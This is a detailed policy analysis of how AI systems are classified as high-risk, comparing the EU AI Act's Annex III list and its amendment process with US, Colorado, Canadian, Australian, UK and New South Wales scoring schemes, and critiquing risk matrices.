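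The Act told the Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November, did not report that a final version had been adopted. The draft is therefore the best available guide, but parts of it are already out of date. For example, it still gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for older systems, a date the amendments have since replaced.

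### The US list of presumed uses

For US federal agencies, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It then lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including safety-critical functions of infrastructure, medical diagnosis, and risk assessments of individuals in law enforcement.

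The definition can override the list, a relationship that Annex I and Annex III do not have. An unlisted use is still high-impact if it meets the definition, so an agency that does not find its system on the list must still check the definition. A listed use is only presumed to be high-impact, and agency officials can rebut that presumption by determining that the particular system does not meet the definition. They might do so for software that helps a hospital store scans but has no part in diagnosis.

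Under a waiver, unlike a rebuttal, the system stays high-impact, but the agency's chief AI officer excuses it from one or more of the required practices. The officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations. The second ground is broad, and the official who applies it works for the agency that wants to use the system.

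The phrase "principal basis" leaves agencies more room for interpretation than Annex III leaves providers. Under the memorandum, a system can be high-impact even with human oversight, so adding a reviewer does not determine the classification, as in the EU. But an agency could argue that its officers rely mainly on evidence other than the score. In the EU, the same score would usually be high-risk if its use were on the list, because evaluating an individual case rules out the exemption for preparatory tasks.

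The two schemes also differ in who makes the first decision. In the EU, the provider does, and it knows the system but may never see it in use. In the US, the agency decides. It may know little about the model, but it knows how its officers work, so it is better placed to judge how much an output influences a decision. However, it also has an incentive to avoid high-impact status, which means more work before it can use the system.

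### What a list does well

A provider can consult a list before building anything. A company planning software to rank job applicants can see at once that recruitment is in Annex III and budget for the high-risk requirements, or plan a different product. A scoring method gives a firm answer only once the details of the system and its setting are settled.

Checking a classification against the list also takes little work, since an outsider often needs only the vendor's brochure and Annex III. A score for severity or reversibility is harder to check because the checker would have to repeat the judgements behind it. With a list, an authority with few technical staff could therefore examine many classifications instead of a handful.

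A classification under Annex III also has the same effect in every member state, as the Commission stresses. A provider of exam-marking software therefore does not have to persuade 27 authorities, each with its own view of how serious a wrong mark is, and it cannot gain by moving to the country whose authority is most lenient.

These advantages are strongest when a system clearly matches an entry or clearly does not, and weaker when somebody must decide whether a task is "narrow" or an influence "material". Annex III is a few pages long, while the Commission's draft explanation of it is almost 150 pages. Two careful providers could read both and still disagree about whether a search tool is high-risk if it changes the order in which an officer sees evidence.

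## Why fixed lists go out of date and how they are amended

A list of high-risk uses records what lawmakers considered dangerous when they wrote it. The EU finished negotiating the AI Act, including the list in Annex III, around the end of 2023. By the summer of 2025, governments, companies and campaigners were asking the European Commission about uses that the list did not clearly cover. The Commission can add some of these itself, but others need new legislation, which could take years.

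### How lists fail

Sometimes a new kind of use fits none of a list's areas. Most areas in Annex III concern institutions with power over people, such as employers, schools, courts and the police. A companion chatbot, which people talk to for friendship or emotional support, does not decide whether anyone gets a job or a visa, but it could still do serious harm, for example by encouraging a user's suicidal thoughts.

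A use can also fall within a listed area but match none of its entries. Annex III covers AI that assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance, but not for motor, home or disability insurance. Software could therefore leave the high-risk tier when an insurer switches it from health to disability policies, although customers may depend on both.

Other entries cover harmless versions of a dangerous use. One education entry covers AI that evaluates learning outcomes in schools. That includes software that marks a final exam but, read literally, also a vocabulary quiz that uses each pupil's last ten answers to choose the next ten words. The quiz may not qualify for an exemption, because evaluating a pupil's performance probably counts as profiling. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) lists excessive demands on high-risk systems among the Act's main problems, and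 entries that cover trivial systems make that problem worse.

Providers can also design products around a list's wording. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data. A companion chatbot that detects distress in a user's voice is therefore on the Annex III list, but its provider could take it out of the high-risk tier by removing the voice feature and detecting distress only in typed messages. *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems Under the AI Act* (Cabral, 2025) argues that a provider also has less reason to add safeguards once it finds that its product is not on a closed list.

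Lawmakers can change a list even when the risks stay the same, because companies that pay for compliance lobby them to remove their products or lighten the duties. In 2026, after criticism from industry, the EU moved machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable rules, and Colorado replaced its AI law before it took effect.

### The Commission's first annual review

Article 112 of the Act requires the European Commission to assess every year whether to amend Annex III and the list of banned practices. The first assessment, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (20 May 2026), proposed no change to Annex III but flagged several uses for monitoring. The Commission based the assessment on talks with member states, a public consultation and a database of AI incidents.

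Many member states told the Commission in May and June 2025 that they saw no need to amend Annex III, and seven confirmed this in writing. One asked whether therapy chatbots that fall outside the medical device rules should be high-risk. Another suggestion was to add AI that helps authorities grant driving licences, firearms licences and permits to work with explosives. The Commission found "scant evidence" that such systems met the criteria and decided to keep monitoring them.

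The public consultation, which ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025, drew 547 responses, including 150 from companies and 56 from civil society organisations. About 20% of respondents proposed new uses, broader entries or new areas, and most did not support removing any use. The European Commission concluded that a substantial number considered the list adequate, but it counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied. The consultation also covered other parts of the high-risk rules, so some respondents who skipped it may have had no opinion on the list. The responses are therefore better evidence of dissatisfaction with the list than of support for it.

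The Commission looked for evidence of actual harm in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers reports mostly from the media. The monitor recorded 3,791 incidents between 1 January 2024 and 31 May 2025. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. About 10% concerned AI in regulated products, mainly medical devices and self-driving vehicles. The Commission also set aside hypothetical incidents and those that the Act's transparency duties should address.

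That left about 30% of the incidents, or roughly 1,100, for closer study. Two thirds of these involved practices that the Act bans or might need to ban. The other third, roughly 380, fell in Annex III areas. Many of these matched a listed use, including one in which an algorithm flagged housing benefit recipients for fraud and led to unnecessary investigations. But a "considerable number" did not clearly match any listed use, and many of those were political disinformation campaigns that used deepfakes. The Commission gave no exact figure because the incident summaries were often too short to classify reliably.

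Unlisted uses in existing areas therefore account for at most about a tenth of the recorded incidents. The review could not produce a similar estimate for uses that fit no area. The European Commission left the review of areas for a later report, so none of its six incident categories was for harms that the Act might cover under a new area.

The table shows the main uses that the Commission flagged in connection with Annex III.

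| Use | Who or what raised it | Nearest entry or area in Annex III |
|---|---|---|
| Companion and mental-support chatbots | A member state and consultation respondents | Emotion recognition, for some; none for most |
| Screening tenants; deciding who can get telecoms or utility services | Consultation respondents | Credit scoring |
| Motor, home, disability and professional liability insurance | Consultation respondents | Life and health insurance |
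| Emergency decisions such as evacuations and lockdowns | Consultation respondents | Handling emergency calls |
| Collecting and enforcing debts | Consultation respondents | Essential services, or justice |
| Infrastructure systems that are not safety components | Consultation respondents | Critical infrastructure |
| Granting driving, firearms and explosives permits | A member state | None named |
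| Political disinformation | Incident database | Influencing elections |

The Commission did not promise a date for deciding on any of these uses. But a company planning to sell tenant-screening software, for example, can treat the table as a list of likely additions and start collecting evidence of safety and fairness before the law requires it.

### What media reports leave out

The European Commission acknowledges that the incident data are incomplete and unverified, and that many incidents happened outside Europe. The data were also almost a year old when the Commission published its review.

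Relying on the media also favours harms that journalists can see. A deepfake of a politician is meant to be public, but a tenant rejected by a landlord's software usually sees only the refusal. The flagged uses fit this pattern, since the incident data pointed to disinformation, while tenant screening, other kinds of insurance and debt collection all came from the consultation.

A lack of recorded incidents is therefore weak evidence that a use is safe, particularly when the people it harms cannot tell that AI was involved. The Commission still relied partly on this evidence when it decided that AI for independent learning did not belong on the list. That decision may be right, since people can easily abandon a poor language-learning app, but inferring safety from a lack of incidents would be risky for tenant screening.

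### How the Commission can add a use

The Commission can amend Annex III through delegated acts, which are rules that lawmakers have empowered it to adopt. Article 7, *Amendments to Annex III*, sets two conditions for adding a use or modifying an entry. The use must fall in one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as uses already on the list.

To judge the risk, the Commission must consider eleven criteria. Four concern the system: its intended purpose, how widely people use it, what data it processes, and how autonomously it acts and whether a human can override it. Three concern harm: what harm the system has already caused, how severe and widespread the harm could become, and how reversible it would be. The Commission must also consider whether the people affected can opt out and whether they are in a weaker position than the deployer. The last two criteria are the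 system's benefits and the protection that other EU laws already give.

The Act does not specify which listed use to compare with a new one. The list ranges from software that targets job advertisements to software that predicts who will commit crimes, so a new use might pose more risk than one and less than the other. In its review, the European Commission compared uses within the same area. It decided that cameras for detecting traffic offences were less risky than the listed law enforcement uses, mainly because administrative offences have less intrusive consequences than crimes.

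A use can also be added to the list before it has caused harm, because "significant concerns" about likely harm count under Article 7. In practice, the Commission asked for more, describing the threshold as "a demonstrable and comparable risk" and repeatedly citing a lack of empirical evidence as a reason to wait.

Once the Commission adopts a delegated act, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have three months to object. Either can extend that period by three months. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which amended the Act, kept this procedure. The Commission's power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal.

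The Commission can remove a use only if it no longer poses any significant risk and its removal would not lower the overall level of protection in EU law. It can also change the conditions under which listed systems are exempt. As Cabral explains, this power lets the Commission exempt harmless versions of a listed use or end the exemption for systems that prove dangerous, but not add a new use.

Cabral's main criticism is that the Commission can do nothing about a dangerous use that fits none of the eight areas. Adding an area requires legislation. Under Article 112, the Commission must report by 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether to extend existing areas or add new ones.

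### The delay for companion chatbots

A member state raised therapy chatbots with the European Commission in the spring of 2025, and consultation respondents raised both therapy and companion chatbots that summer. A year later, the Commission confirmed that most therapy chatbots did not match any Annex III use. It said it would monitor both kinds of chatbot closely "in the coming years" and that its next annual assessment was due in 2026.

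A delegated act would be the fastest way to list these chatbots, if the Commission could fit them into an existing area. It might argue that emotional support is an essential private service. If it adopted the act in mid-2027 and nobody objected, the listing could take effect by the end of that year, about two and a half years after the member state raised the issue. But a provider could challenge the act in court by arguing that a companion app is not essential.

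Adding a new area would take longer. The Digital Omnibus took eight months from proposal to entry into force, while Cabral cites a narrow amendment to the EU's Cybersecurity Act that took more than a year and a half to reach approval. On those timings, if the Commission proposed a new area in August 2028, when its review of areas is due, it would become law between spring 2029 and early 2030. The AI Act originally gave providers two years to comply for Annex III systems, and a similar period would delay the new area's requirements until 2031 or 2032.

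The Commission can propose an amendment to the Act whenever it considers one necessary, without waiting until 2028. The dates above show how long the normal review cycle could take if there is no pressure to act sooner.

Other rules give users some protection in the meantime. The European Commission notes that the Act bans the most manipulative chatbots and requires providers to tell users that they are talking to a machine. Data protection law also applies, and the largest online platforms must assess and reduce the risks of their services. A chatbot marketed as a treatment for depression falls under the medical device rules. These come closest to a high-risk listing because they require evidence of safety before release, but a provider can often avoid them by marketing the chatbot as a wellbeing tool.

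### What the EU changed in 2026

News and commentary date the Digital Omnibus to May, June or July 2026 because they refer to different stages. Negotiators agreed on the text in May. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on 29 June. The date in the official title of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is 8 July, when it was signed. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports, and took effect three days later.

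The law did not change the uses in Annex III, but it banned AI systems from generating realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and from generating child sexual abuse material. These two bans have applied since 2 December 2026. In its review, the European Commission had found that the existing bans on manipulation and exploitation did not cover such systems, because the systems do not manipulate their victims into harmful behaviour. But the review can hardly have prompted the new bans, since negotiators agreed on them the same month it came out.

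The wording of the new bans is harder to evade than that of Annex III. A provider breaks the law if it releases a system intended for making such material. It also breaks the law if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical modification and lacks adequate safeguards. A company that sells a general image generator therefore cannot avoid the ban by leaving "undressing" out of its product description. It has to show that its filters work, which is a form of assurance. But this wording provides less certainty, because companies and authorities may disagree about which safeguards are adequate.

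The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union also moved machinery out of the directly applicable rules, citing possible overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Ståhl and Romani (2026), writing for Europe's trade union confederation in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, blame the move on sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and does not brake, leaving no record of what went wrong. They argue that no binding rules will specifically address such failures until the Commission transfers the AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

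The immediate loss is smaller than it seems. The postponed high-risk requirements for regulated products don't start until August 2028, which is also the deadline for the new machinery rules. Workers will be less protected than users of lifts or medical devices only if the Commission misses that deadline or writes weaker rules. That is a real possibility, given how late the Act's own standards and guidelines have been.

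The Commission could not have moved machinery by itself, because its Article 7 powers cover only Annex III. Even there, it can remove a use only after showing that the use no longer poses a significant risk. Parliament and the Council do not have to meet any such test, because they can rewrite the Act.

They also gave the Commission a new way to reduce the AI Act's requirements for some products without changing the lists of high-risk systems. By 2 August 2027, it must specify where other product safety laws already offer equal protection, and it may then limit the Act's requirements for those products.

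Cabral warned in 2025 that amending the Act to add a use could reopen the whole law to discussion. The Digital Omnibus supports this warning, since it banned intimate deepfakes and also delayed the high-risk requirements and narrowed the definition of a safety component.

### Colorado's revision

Colorado replaced its AI law before the original version took effect. That version, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care, and required annual impact assessments. According to Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, the state first set the start date for February 2026, then postponed it to 30 June 2026.

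xAI challenged the Colorado AI Act in federal court, and a judge suspended its enforcement in the spring of 2026. The legislature then passed a replacement, SB 26-189, by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, LawFuel reports. Governor Polis signed it on 14 May. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation, and cites the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay its own rules as other signs of that concern.

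The new law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the high-risk tier. It covers automated technology that "materially influences" consequential decisions about consumers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). These include decisions about education, jobs, loans, healthcare and public benefits. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, also lists home rental and insurance in general. Colorado's list therefore reaches tenant screening and motor insurance, which Annex III does not clearly cover.

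Inclusion on Colorado's list now brings less assurance. The state dropped the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but left in place duties to disclose information and keep records, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. A rejected rental applicant will be able to ask for an explanation and a human review, but the law will not require anyone to assess the software's impact beforehand. The number of uses on a list is therefore a poor measure of how much protection it gives.

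Colorado also passed a separate law on conversational AI, which let legislators regulate chatbots without first deciding whether using one counts as a consequential decision. The EU could do the same. But if a state passes a new law for each kind of product, the same company may have to follow several sets of definitions and duties.

### The case for waiting

The member states that opposed changing Annex III called it premature, mainly because the high-risk rules did not yet apply and the Commission had not published its guidelines on classification. The guidelines may settle some of the flagged cases. Disinformation tools, for example, could already fall under the entry on influencing elections. Waiting has also done little harm so far, because even if the Commission had listed companion chatbots in May 2026, their providers would have had no high-risk requirements to meet before December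 2027.

Stability also matters, because a company that spends two years developing a product for an unlisted use needs some confidence that the use will not be classified as high-risk just before release. If the Commission added uses every year in response to news stories, the list would lose much of the certainty that sets it apart from open criteria.

Lack of experience is a weaker reason for inaction on companion chatbots, because applying the rules to recruitment software will teach regulators little about chatbots that most entries do not cover. The high-risk rules have also been postponed, so regulators will have only eight months of experience with Annex III when the review of areas is due in August 2028. If lack of experience justified inaction in 2026, member states could use the same argument then, and the next review of areas would not be due until 2032.

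### Possible remedies

The most direct remedy for omissions is a general clause that classifies any system posing a high risk as high-risk, whether or not its use is on the list. Cabral proposes that providers test their systems for risk, perhaps using an adapted version of the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment. Systems on the Annex III list would be presumed high-risk unless the provider showed that they met the current conditions for exemption.

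Cabral argues this would also give businesses more certainty. A provider could test its planned product today, instead of releasing it as an unlisted system and later facing rules nobody could have predicted, as happened with general-purpose models. But a provider's own test would not settle its legal position. Two companies with similar companion chatbots could reach opposite conclusions, and neither would know which was right until an authority or court decided.

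A general clause would also give providers more power over their own classification. Cabral replies that the presumption would preserve today's level of protection for listed uses, while enforcement would deter abuse elsewhere. The reply is convincing for listed uses. For unlisted ones, providers would assess their own systems and have an interest in a low-risk result, although even a biased assessment would give authorities something to check. Cabral suggests waiting for the 2028 review, or any earlier reopening of the Act's areas, because companies have already planned around the current Act.

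Rebuttable presumptions address the opposite problem, list entries that cover harmless systems. An authority could release the vocabulary quiz from the high-risk tier if its provider could present evidence that mistakes have no lasting effect on pupils. Under the EU's current rules, such evidence does not help if the quiz profiles pupils. Presumptions also need precise wording. Colorado's draft rules would presume in some circumstances that a system materially influences a decision. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this presumption goes beyond the statute.

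Incident triggers would require regulators to decide whether to list a use once they had received a certain number of credible reports of serious harm. A trigger based on media reports would respond to deepfakes long before tenant screening. Official reports would not correct this under the current Act, because its duty to report serious incidents applies mainly to providers of high-risk systems, and providers of unlisted systems usually don't have to report them. A trigger would work better if it also counted complaints from tenants, patients and consumer groups. It should lead to a decision with published reasons rather than automatic listing, since a single widely reported event can generate dozens of reports.

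Expiry dates would make an entry lapse unless lawmakers renewed it. This would clear out obsolete entries but also let an industry remove protection by delaying a vote. Expiry dates are safer when they apply to lenient provisions. Colorado's new law, for example, gives companies 60 days to correct most violations, but only until 1 January 2030, as 葉 reports. The EU could set similar time limits on monitoring. If the Commission had, say, two years to either list each flagged use or publish its reasons for refusing, companion chatbots could not remain under observation indefinitely.

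## Scoring a system by its context and impact

A scoring scheme can place any system in a tier, including a companion chatbot that matches no entry in Annex III. The rule that combines an assessor's ratings into a tier matters as much as the ratings, because the same ratings can put a system near the bottom under one rule and at the top under another.

### The features that schemes rate

Most schemes use some of the eight features below. Article 7 also requires the European Commission to consider several of them before it adds a use to Annex III.

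| Feature | What the assessor rates | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How much harm a failure does to a person | A death warrants far more testing than a late letter |
| Likelihood | How often harm occurs in a stated period or number of uses | Frequent small errors can do more harm in total than one large one |
| Reversibility | Whether anyone can undo the harm | A benefits office can repay money, but not restore a home that a claimant lost while waiting |
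| Duration | How long the effect lasts | A week without a licence costs a driver less than five years without one |
| Scale | How many people the system affects | Software repeats the same mistake in every similar case |
| Vulnerability | How well those people can avoid, notice or contest the harm | An asylum seeker may not know how to appeal |
| Autonomy | How much the system does before a person can intervene | A person may catch an error before it hurts anyone |
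| Data | How sensitive and how reliable the data are | Sensitive data can leak, and poor data cause errors |

These features overlap. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* has four severity categories, from "catastrophic", which covers death and irreversible environmental damage, to "minor", which covers injuries and errors with no long-term effect. The number of people affected also helps separate the two middle categories. A severity rating based on these categories therefore already includes reversibility, duration and scale. The consequence table in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix* to Australia's federal guidance works similarly, describing a minor loss of access to public services as limited and reversible. A scheme that rates severity this way and then adds points for reversibility counts permanence twice, which its designers should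 do only if they intend to give it extra weight.

Likelihood is the hardest feature to rate for AI. A developer's design determines how a model learns but not what it learns, so nobody can work out its failure rate from the design. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments* treats estimating such probabilities as an open problem. Some schemes avoid the problem. Canada's questionnaire has no separate area for likelihood, and New South Wales has moved away from rating likelihood against impact.

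### How Canada's questionnaire sets a level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, as updated in May 2026, contains 65 questions about risk across six areas, worth up to 169 points in total.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, legal authority, clients from disadvantaged groups |
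| System | 9 | 17 | Capabilities, who built it, who is accountable |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The administrative decision it makes or supports |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health, income and ecosystems; reversibility; duration |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security classification, bias and accuracy |

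Officials decide how many points each question carries. Kaye interviewed two of them for the World Privacy Forum and reports in *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* that they judge how significant a question is compared with the others. The use of personal data, for example, adds points. The weights are therefore a policy judgement about what makes automation risky, and other officials could reasonably choose different ones.

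The department adds up its points to get a raw impact score and divides the result by 169. Up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), up to 50% is Level II (moderate), up to 75% is Level III (high), and anything above that is Level IV (very high). The level determines much of the assurance the department must carry out. In whole points, Level I ends at 42, Level II at 84 and Level III at 126. The official ranges use whole percentages, such as 0–25 and 26–50, so a score of 43 points (25.4%) falls between two levels. The calculations here put such scores in the higher level.

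### Credit for safeguards

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation. Four of them, worth 10 points, concern consultation. The other 37, worth 67 points, cover data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 points, which means 62 or more, deducts 15% from its raw impact score.

A raw score of 90 is 53.3% of 169, which puts a system at Level III. If the system's mitigation score is 62, the department multiplies 90 by 0.85 to get 76.5, or 45.3%, which is Level II. With a mitigation score of 61, the system would stay at 90 points and Level III.

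The deduction lowers a system's level only if its raw score is a little above a cut-off (43 to 49, 85 to 99 or 127 to 149), and never by more than one level. A raw score of 100, for example, becomes 85, which is 50.3% and still Level III. Canada's level therefore mostly reflects inherent risk, with a limited allowance for safeguards.

The allowance is all or nothing. A department that raises its mitigation score from 20 to 60 has probably made its system much safer, but the system's level does not change. Adding a single minor safeguard that raises the score from 61 to 62 may lower the level. A department can also qualify without consulting anyone, because the other mitigation questions are worth 87% of the total.

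The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that prioritises claims gave a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, using an earlier version of the questionnaire. There was no deduction, so the final score was also 30, which is in Level I.

Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production. The first time, the mitigation answers describe plans. The second time is supposed to confirm that the answers match the system the department built. The directive then requires safeguards based on the system's level, and implementing them does not lower that level, however well the department does it.

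### How adding points can hide a severe harm

When a scheme adds points across areas, low scores in some areas can offset a very high score in another. Under Canada's formula, a system with full marks for decision (8) and impact (52) and zero everywhere else would score 60 points, or 35.5%, which is only Level II, "moderate impact".

The opposite system has the maximum score for project, system, algorithm and data, and zero for decision and impact. It scores 109 points, or 64.5%, which is Level III. The formula therefore gives a higher score to a system with no recorded effects than to one with the worst possible answers about its effects.

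Both are tests of the arithmetic, and real answers may never combine in these ways. A system with such grave effects would probably use personal information and serve vulnerable people, which would earn it points in other areas. It would need 25 more points to reach Level III and 67 more to reach Level IV. But the score does depend heavily on data. A system with no points in that area can score at most 114, or 67.5%, so it cannot reach Level IV however severely it affects people.

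Severe harm of a single kind is a more realistic problem. The 52 impact points are spread over 20 questions, an average of 2.6 each, so a system that could ruin people's health but does not affect their privacy, equality or income would get only some of them.

Kaye warns that misinterpreted scores can create risks of their own. "Moderate impact" means that a system earned between a quarter and a half of the available points, but it could be mistaken for a measure of how badly the system could hurt someone. A manager who sees only the level cannot tell a system with many mild problems from one with a single grave problem. The published answers show the difference, so a reviewer should read those about impact before accepting the level.

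### Unknown answers

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but lenient for risk questions, because an unknown risk is scored as if it were low.

The average risk question is worth 2.6 points, so ten unknown answers of average weight could leave up to 26 points uncounted, or 15% of the scale. A system that scored 80 with those ten questions unresolved would be in Level II, but could belong well inside Level III. This is most likely to happen at the start of the design phase, when a department knows least about the system. The department may then budget for Level II and discover shortly before launch that it must meet Level III requirements.

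### Taking the highest single rating

The Australian federal government's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025) requires officials who are unsure or disagree about a rating to choose the higher one. This gives a team a reason to resolve the uncertainty, since good evidence could lower its rating. It also means a poorly documented but harmless system may get more scrutiny than it needs.

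The Australian tool covers eight kinds of risk, including the risk of making public services less accessible. For each one, an official rates likelihood and consequence, then looks up the resulting risk rating in a matrix. The highest of the eight ratings becomes the system's overall rating. If all eight are low, the official can recommend skipping the full assessment, but a second official must agree. If any is medium or higher, the agency must complete the full assessment, change the system's scope or function until every rating is low, or abandon the project.

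Under this rule, low ratings for other kinds of harm do not offset a grave one. The option to change the scope is also useful. An agency whose chatbot is risky only because it gives medical advice can remove that function and keep the rest.

The rule gives the same result for a system with one medium risk as for a system with eight, although the second probably deserves more attention. It also lets a single overcautious rating trigger a full assessment. Suppose a harmless system has a 10% chance of a mistaken medium rating for each of the eight kinds of risk. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 57% (1 − 0.9⁸), so more than half of such systems would go through a full assessment unnecessarily. This share grows as a scheme includes more kinds of risk.

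### Severity and likelihood matrices

A risk matrix is a grid that gives a rating for each combination of likelihood and severity. The table below rearranges one from the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*, an earlier version of the Australian guidance, to show which likelihoods lead to each rating.

| Consequence | Likelihoods rated low | Likelihoods rated medium | Likelihoods rated high |
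|---|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | Rare, unlikely or possible | Likely or almost certain | None |
| Minor | Rare or unlikely | Possible, likely or almost certain | None |
| Moderate | Rare | Unlikely, possible or likely | Almost certain |
| Major | None | Rare or unlikely | Possible, likely or almost certain |
| Severe | None | Rare | All the others |

In this matrix, a severe consequence never gets a low rating, even if it is rare. Only six of the 25 cells are low. If an agency combined the matrix with the highest-rating rule, a system would avoid the full assessment only if it landed in one of those six cells for all eight kinds of risk.

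Teams using the UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. A rare catastrophe scores 5 (1 × 5), the same as a negligible harm that is almost certain (5 × 1). Teams may give more weight to the risks that matter most to their organisation. When one risk could have several outcomes, they can weight each outcome or use the highest impact score.

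Matrices are popular because a team can fill one in during a meeting without any data. But the risk analyst Cox showed in 2008 that they can rank risks wrongly. He calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%.

Each probability band covers a wide range of probabilities. In the UK toolkit, "rare" means any probability below 5%, so a 4% risk gets the same score as one a thousand times smaller. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments* has an "occasional" band that runs from one in a thousand to one in ten.

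Bands can also reverse the order of two risks. Suppose an impact score of 2 covers losses from €10,000 to €100,000. One system has a 19% chance of causing a loss of €95,000, and another has a 21% chance of causing a loss of €11,000. The UK likelihood bands divide at 20%, so the first system gets a likelihood score of 2 and a total of 4 (2 × 2), while the second gets a likelihood score of 3 and a total of 6 (3 × 2). Yet the average loss is about €18,000 for the first system and €2,300 for the second.

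Cox's most surprising result is that a matrix can do worse than ranking risks at random when probability falls as severity rises. Eight to Late (2009), a blog, works through the proof. A small example uses a matrix with two bands on each side, divided at a probability of 50% and a severity of 50 out of 100. A risk is rated high if both its probability and severity are high, medium if only one is, and low if neither is.

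| Risk | Probability | Severity | Matrix rating | Probability × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 5 | Medium | 3.5 |
| B | 5% | 70 | Medium | 3.5 |
| C | 40% | 35 | Low | 14 |
| D | 35% | 40 | Low | 14 |

The two risks rated medium are only a quarter as large as the two rated low. Anyone who uses the ratings to compare a medium risk with a low one gets the order wrong in all four possible pairs, while tossing a coin would get two right on average.

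This pattern is probably common in AI because organisations tend to fix or withdraw systems that often cause serious harm. The systems still in use would then mostly cause frequent mild harms or rare severe ones.

The critique assumes that probability multiplied by severity is the right measure of risk. Someone who puts severity first could defend ranking B above C and D, but ranking A above them is much harder to defend because its harm is trivial. Matrices are most reliable for separating extreme cases and least reliable near the boundaries between bands, so a second assessor should review any system that would change tier if one rating moved by a single band.

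### Questions that force a top tier

A certain answer to a gate question puts a system in the top tier, whatever the other answers are. The Australian state of New South Wales built gate questions into its AI Assessment Framework, launched in January 2026. *Building Trust in Government AI*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes the design. CSIRO's data science unit helped refine and test the framework.

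The framework separates intrinsic risks from design risks. Intrinsic risks would exist even if a person or conventional software did the task. They depend on the system's purpose, whether harm could be irreversible, and who is affected and how vulnerable they are. Design risks come from choices such as how much autonomy the system has, where the agency hosts it and whether people can get a mistake corrected. A use is high-risk by default if it inherently involves health, safety or fundamental rights, or if its harms could be irreversible. Better design can reduce the overall risk but cannot remove the intrinsic part.

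Three more layers follow these gates. The first looks for dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data in a system that offers no redress. The second catches high risks that the earlier layers missed. The last adds up a score and compares it with the earlier results, flagging a system as an unusual case if its score is low but an earlier layer found a high risk. The imaginary Canadian system with full marks for impact and zero for data would therefore not go unnoticed.

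An agency starts with 16 questions, which take about 15 minutes. The previous assessment took more than 40 hours, according to the NSW Government, and agencies had to rate the level of risk themselves. The framework's scoring logic now calculates the rating, so agencies can no longer choose a convenient tier directly, although they still supply the answers used to calculate it.

The criteria for committee review are broad. The NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* gives the example of a public chatbot that helps people apply for government services. The chatbot is high-risk because it could collect sensitive personal information and influence the advice people receive, so it goes to an AI Review Committee. It might not count as high-risk under Annex III of the EU AI Act, since it does not decide who is eligible for anything. Committee review makes sense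 if people could lose a benefit by following bad advice. But if every agency builds such a chatbot, the committee will have less time for systems that decide eligibility.

CSIRO tested the framework's logic on more than 2,400 AI use cases and found that it consistently identified the high-risk ones. This is encouraging, but only 20 of them were reference cases with a known risk level. Even if those 20 had been a random sample and the framework had classified them all correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. The sample was not random, and some of the 20 came from the AI Act and databases of AI incidents, which are also among the framework's sources. The test is therefore better evidence of how consistently the framework applies its own principles than of how it handles unfamiliar systems.

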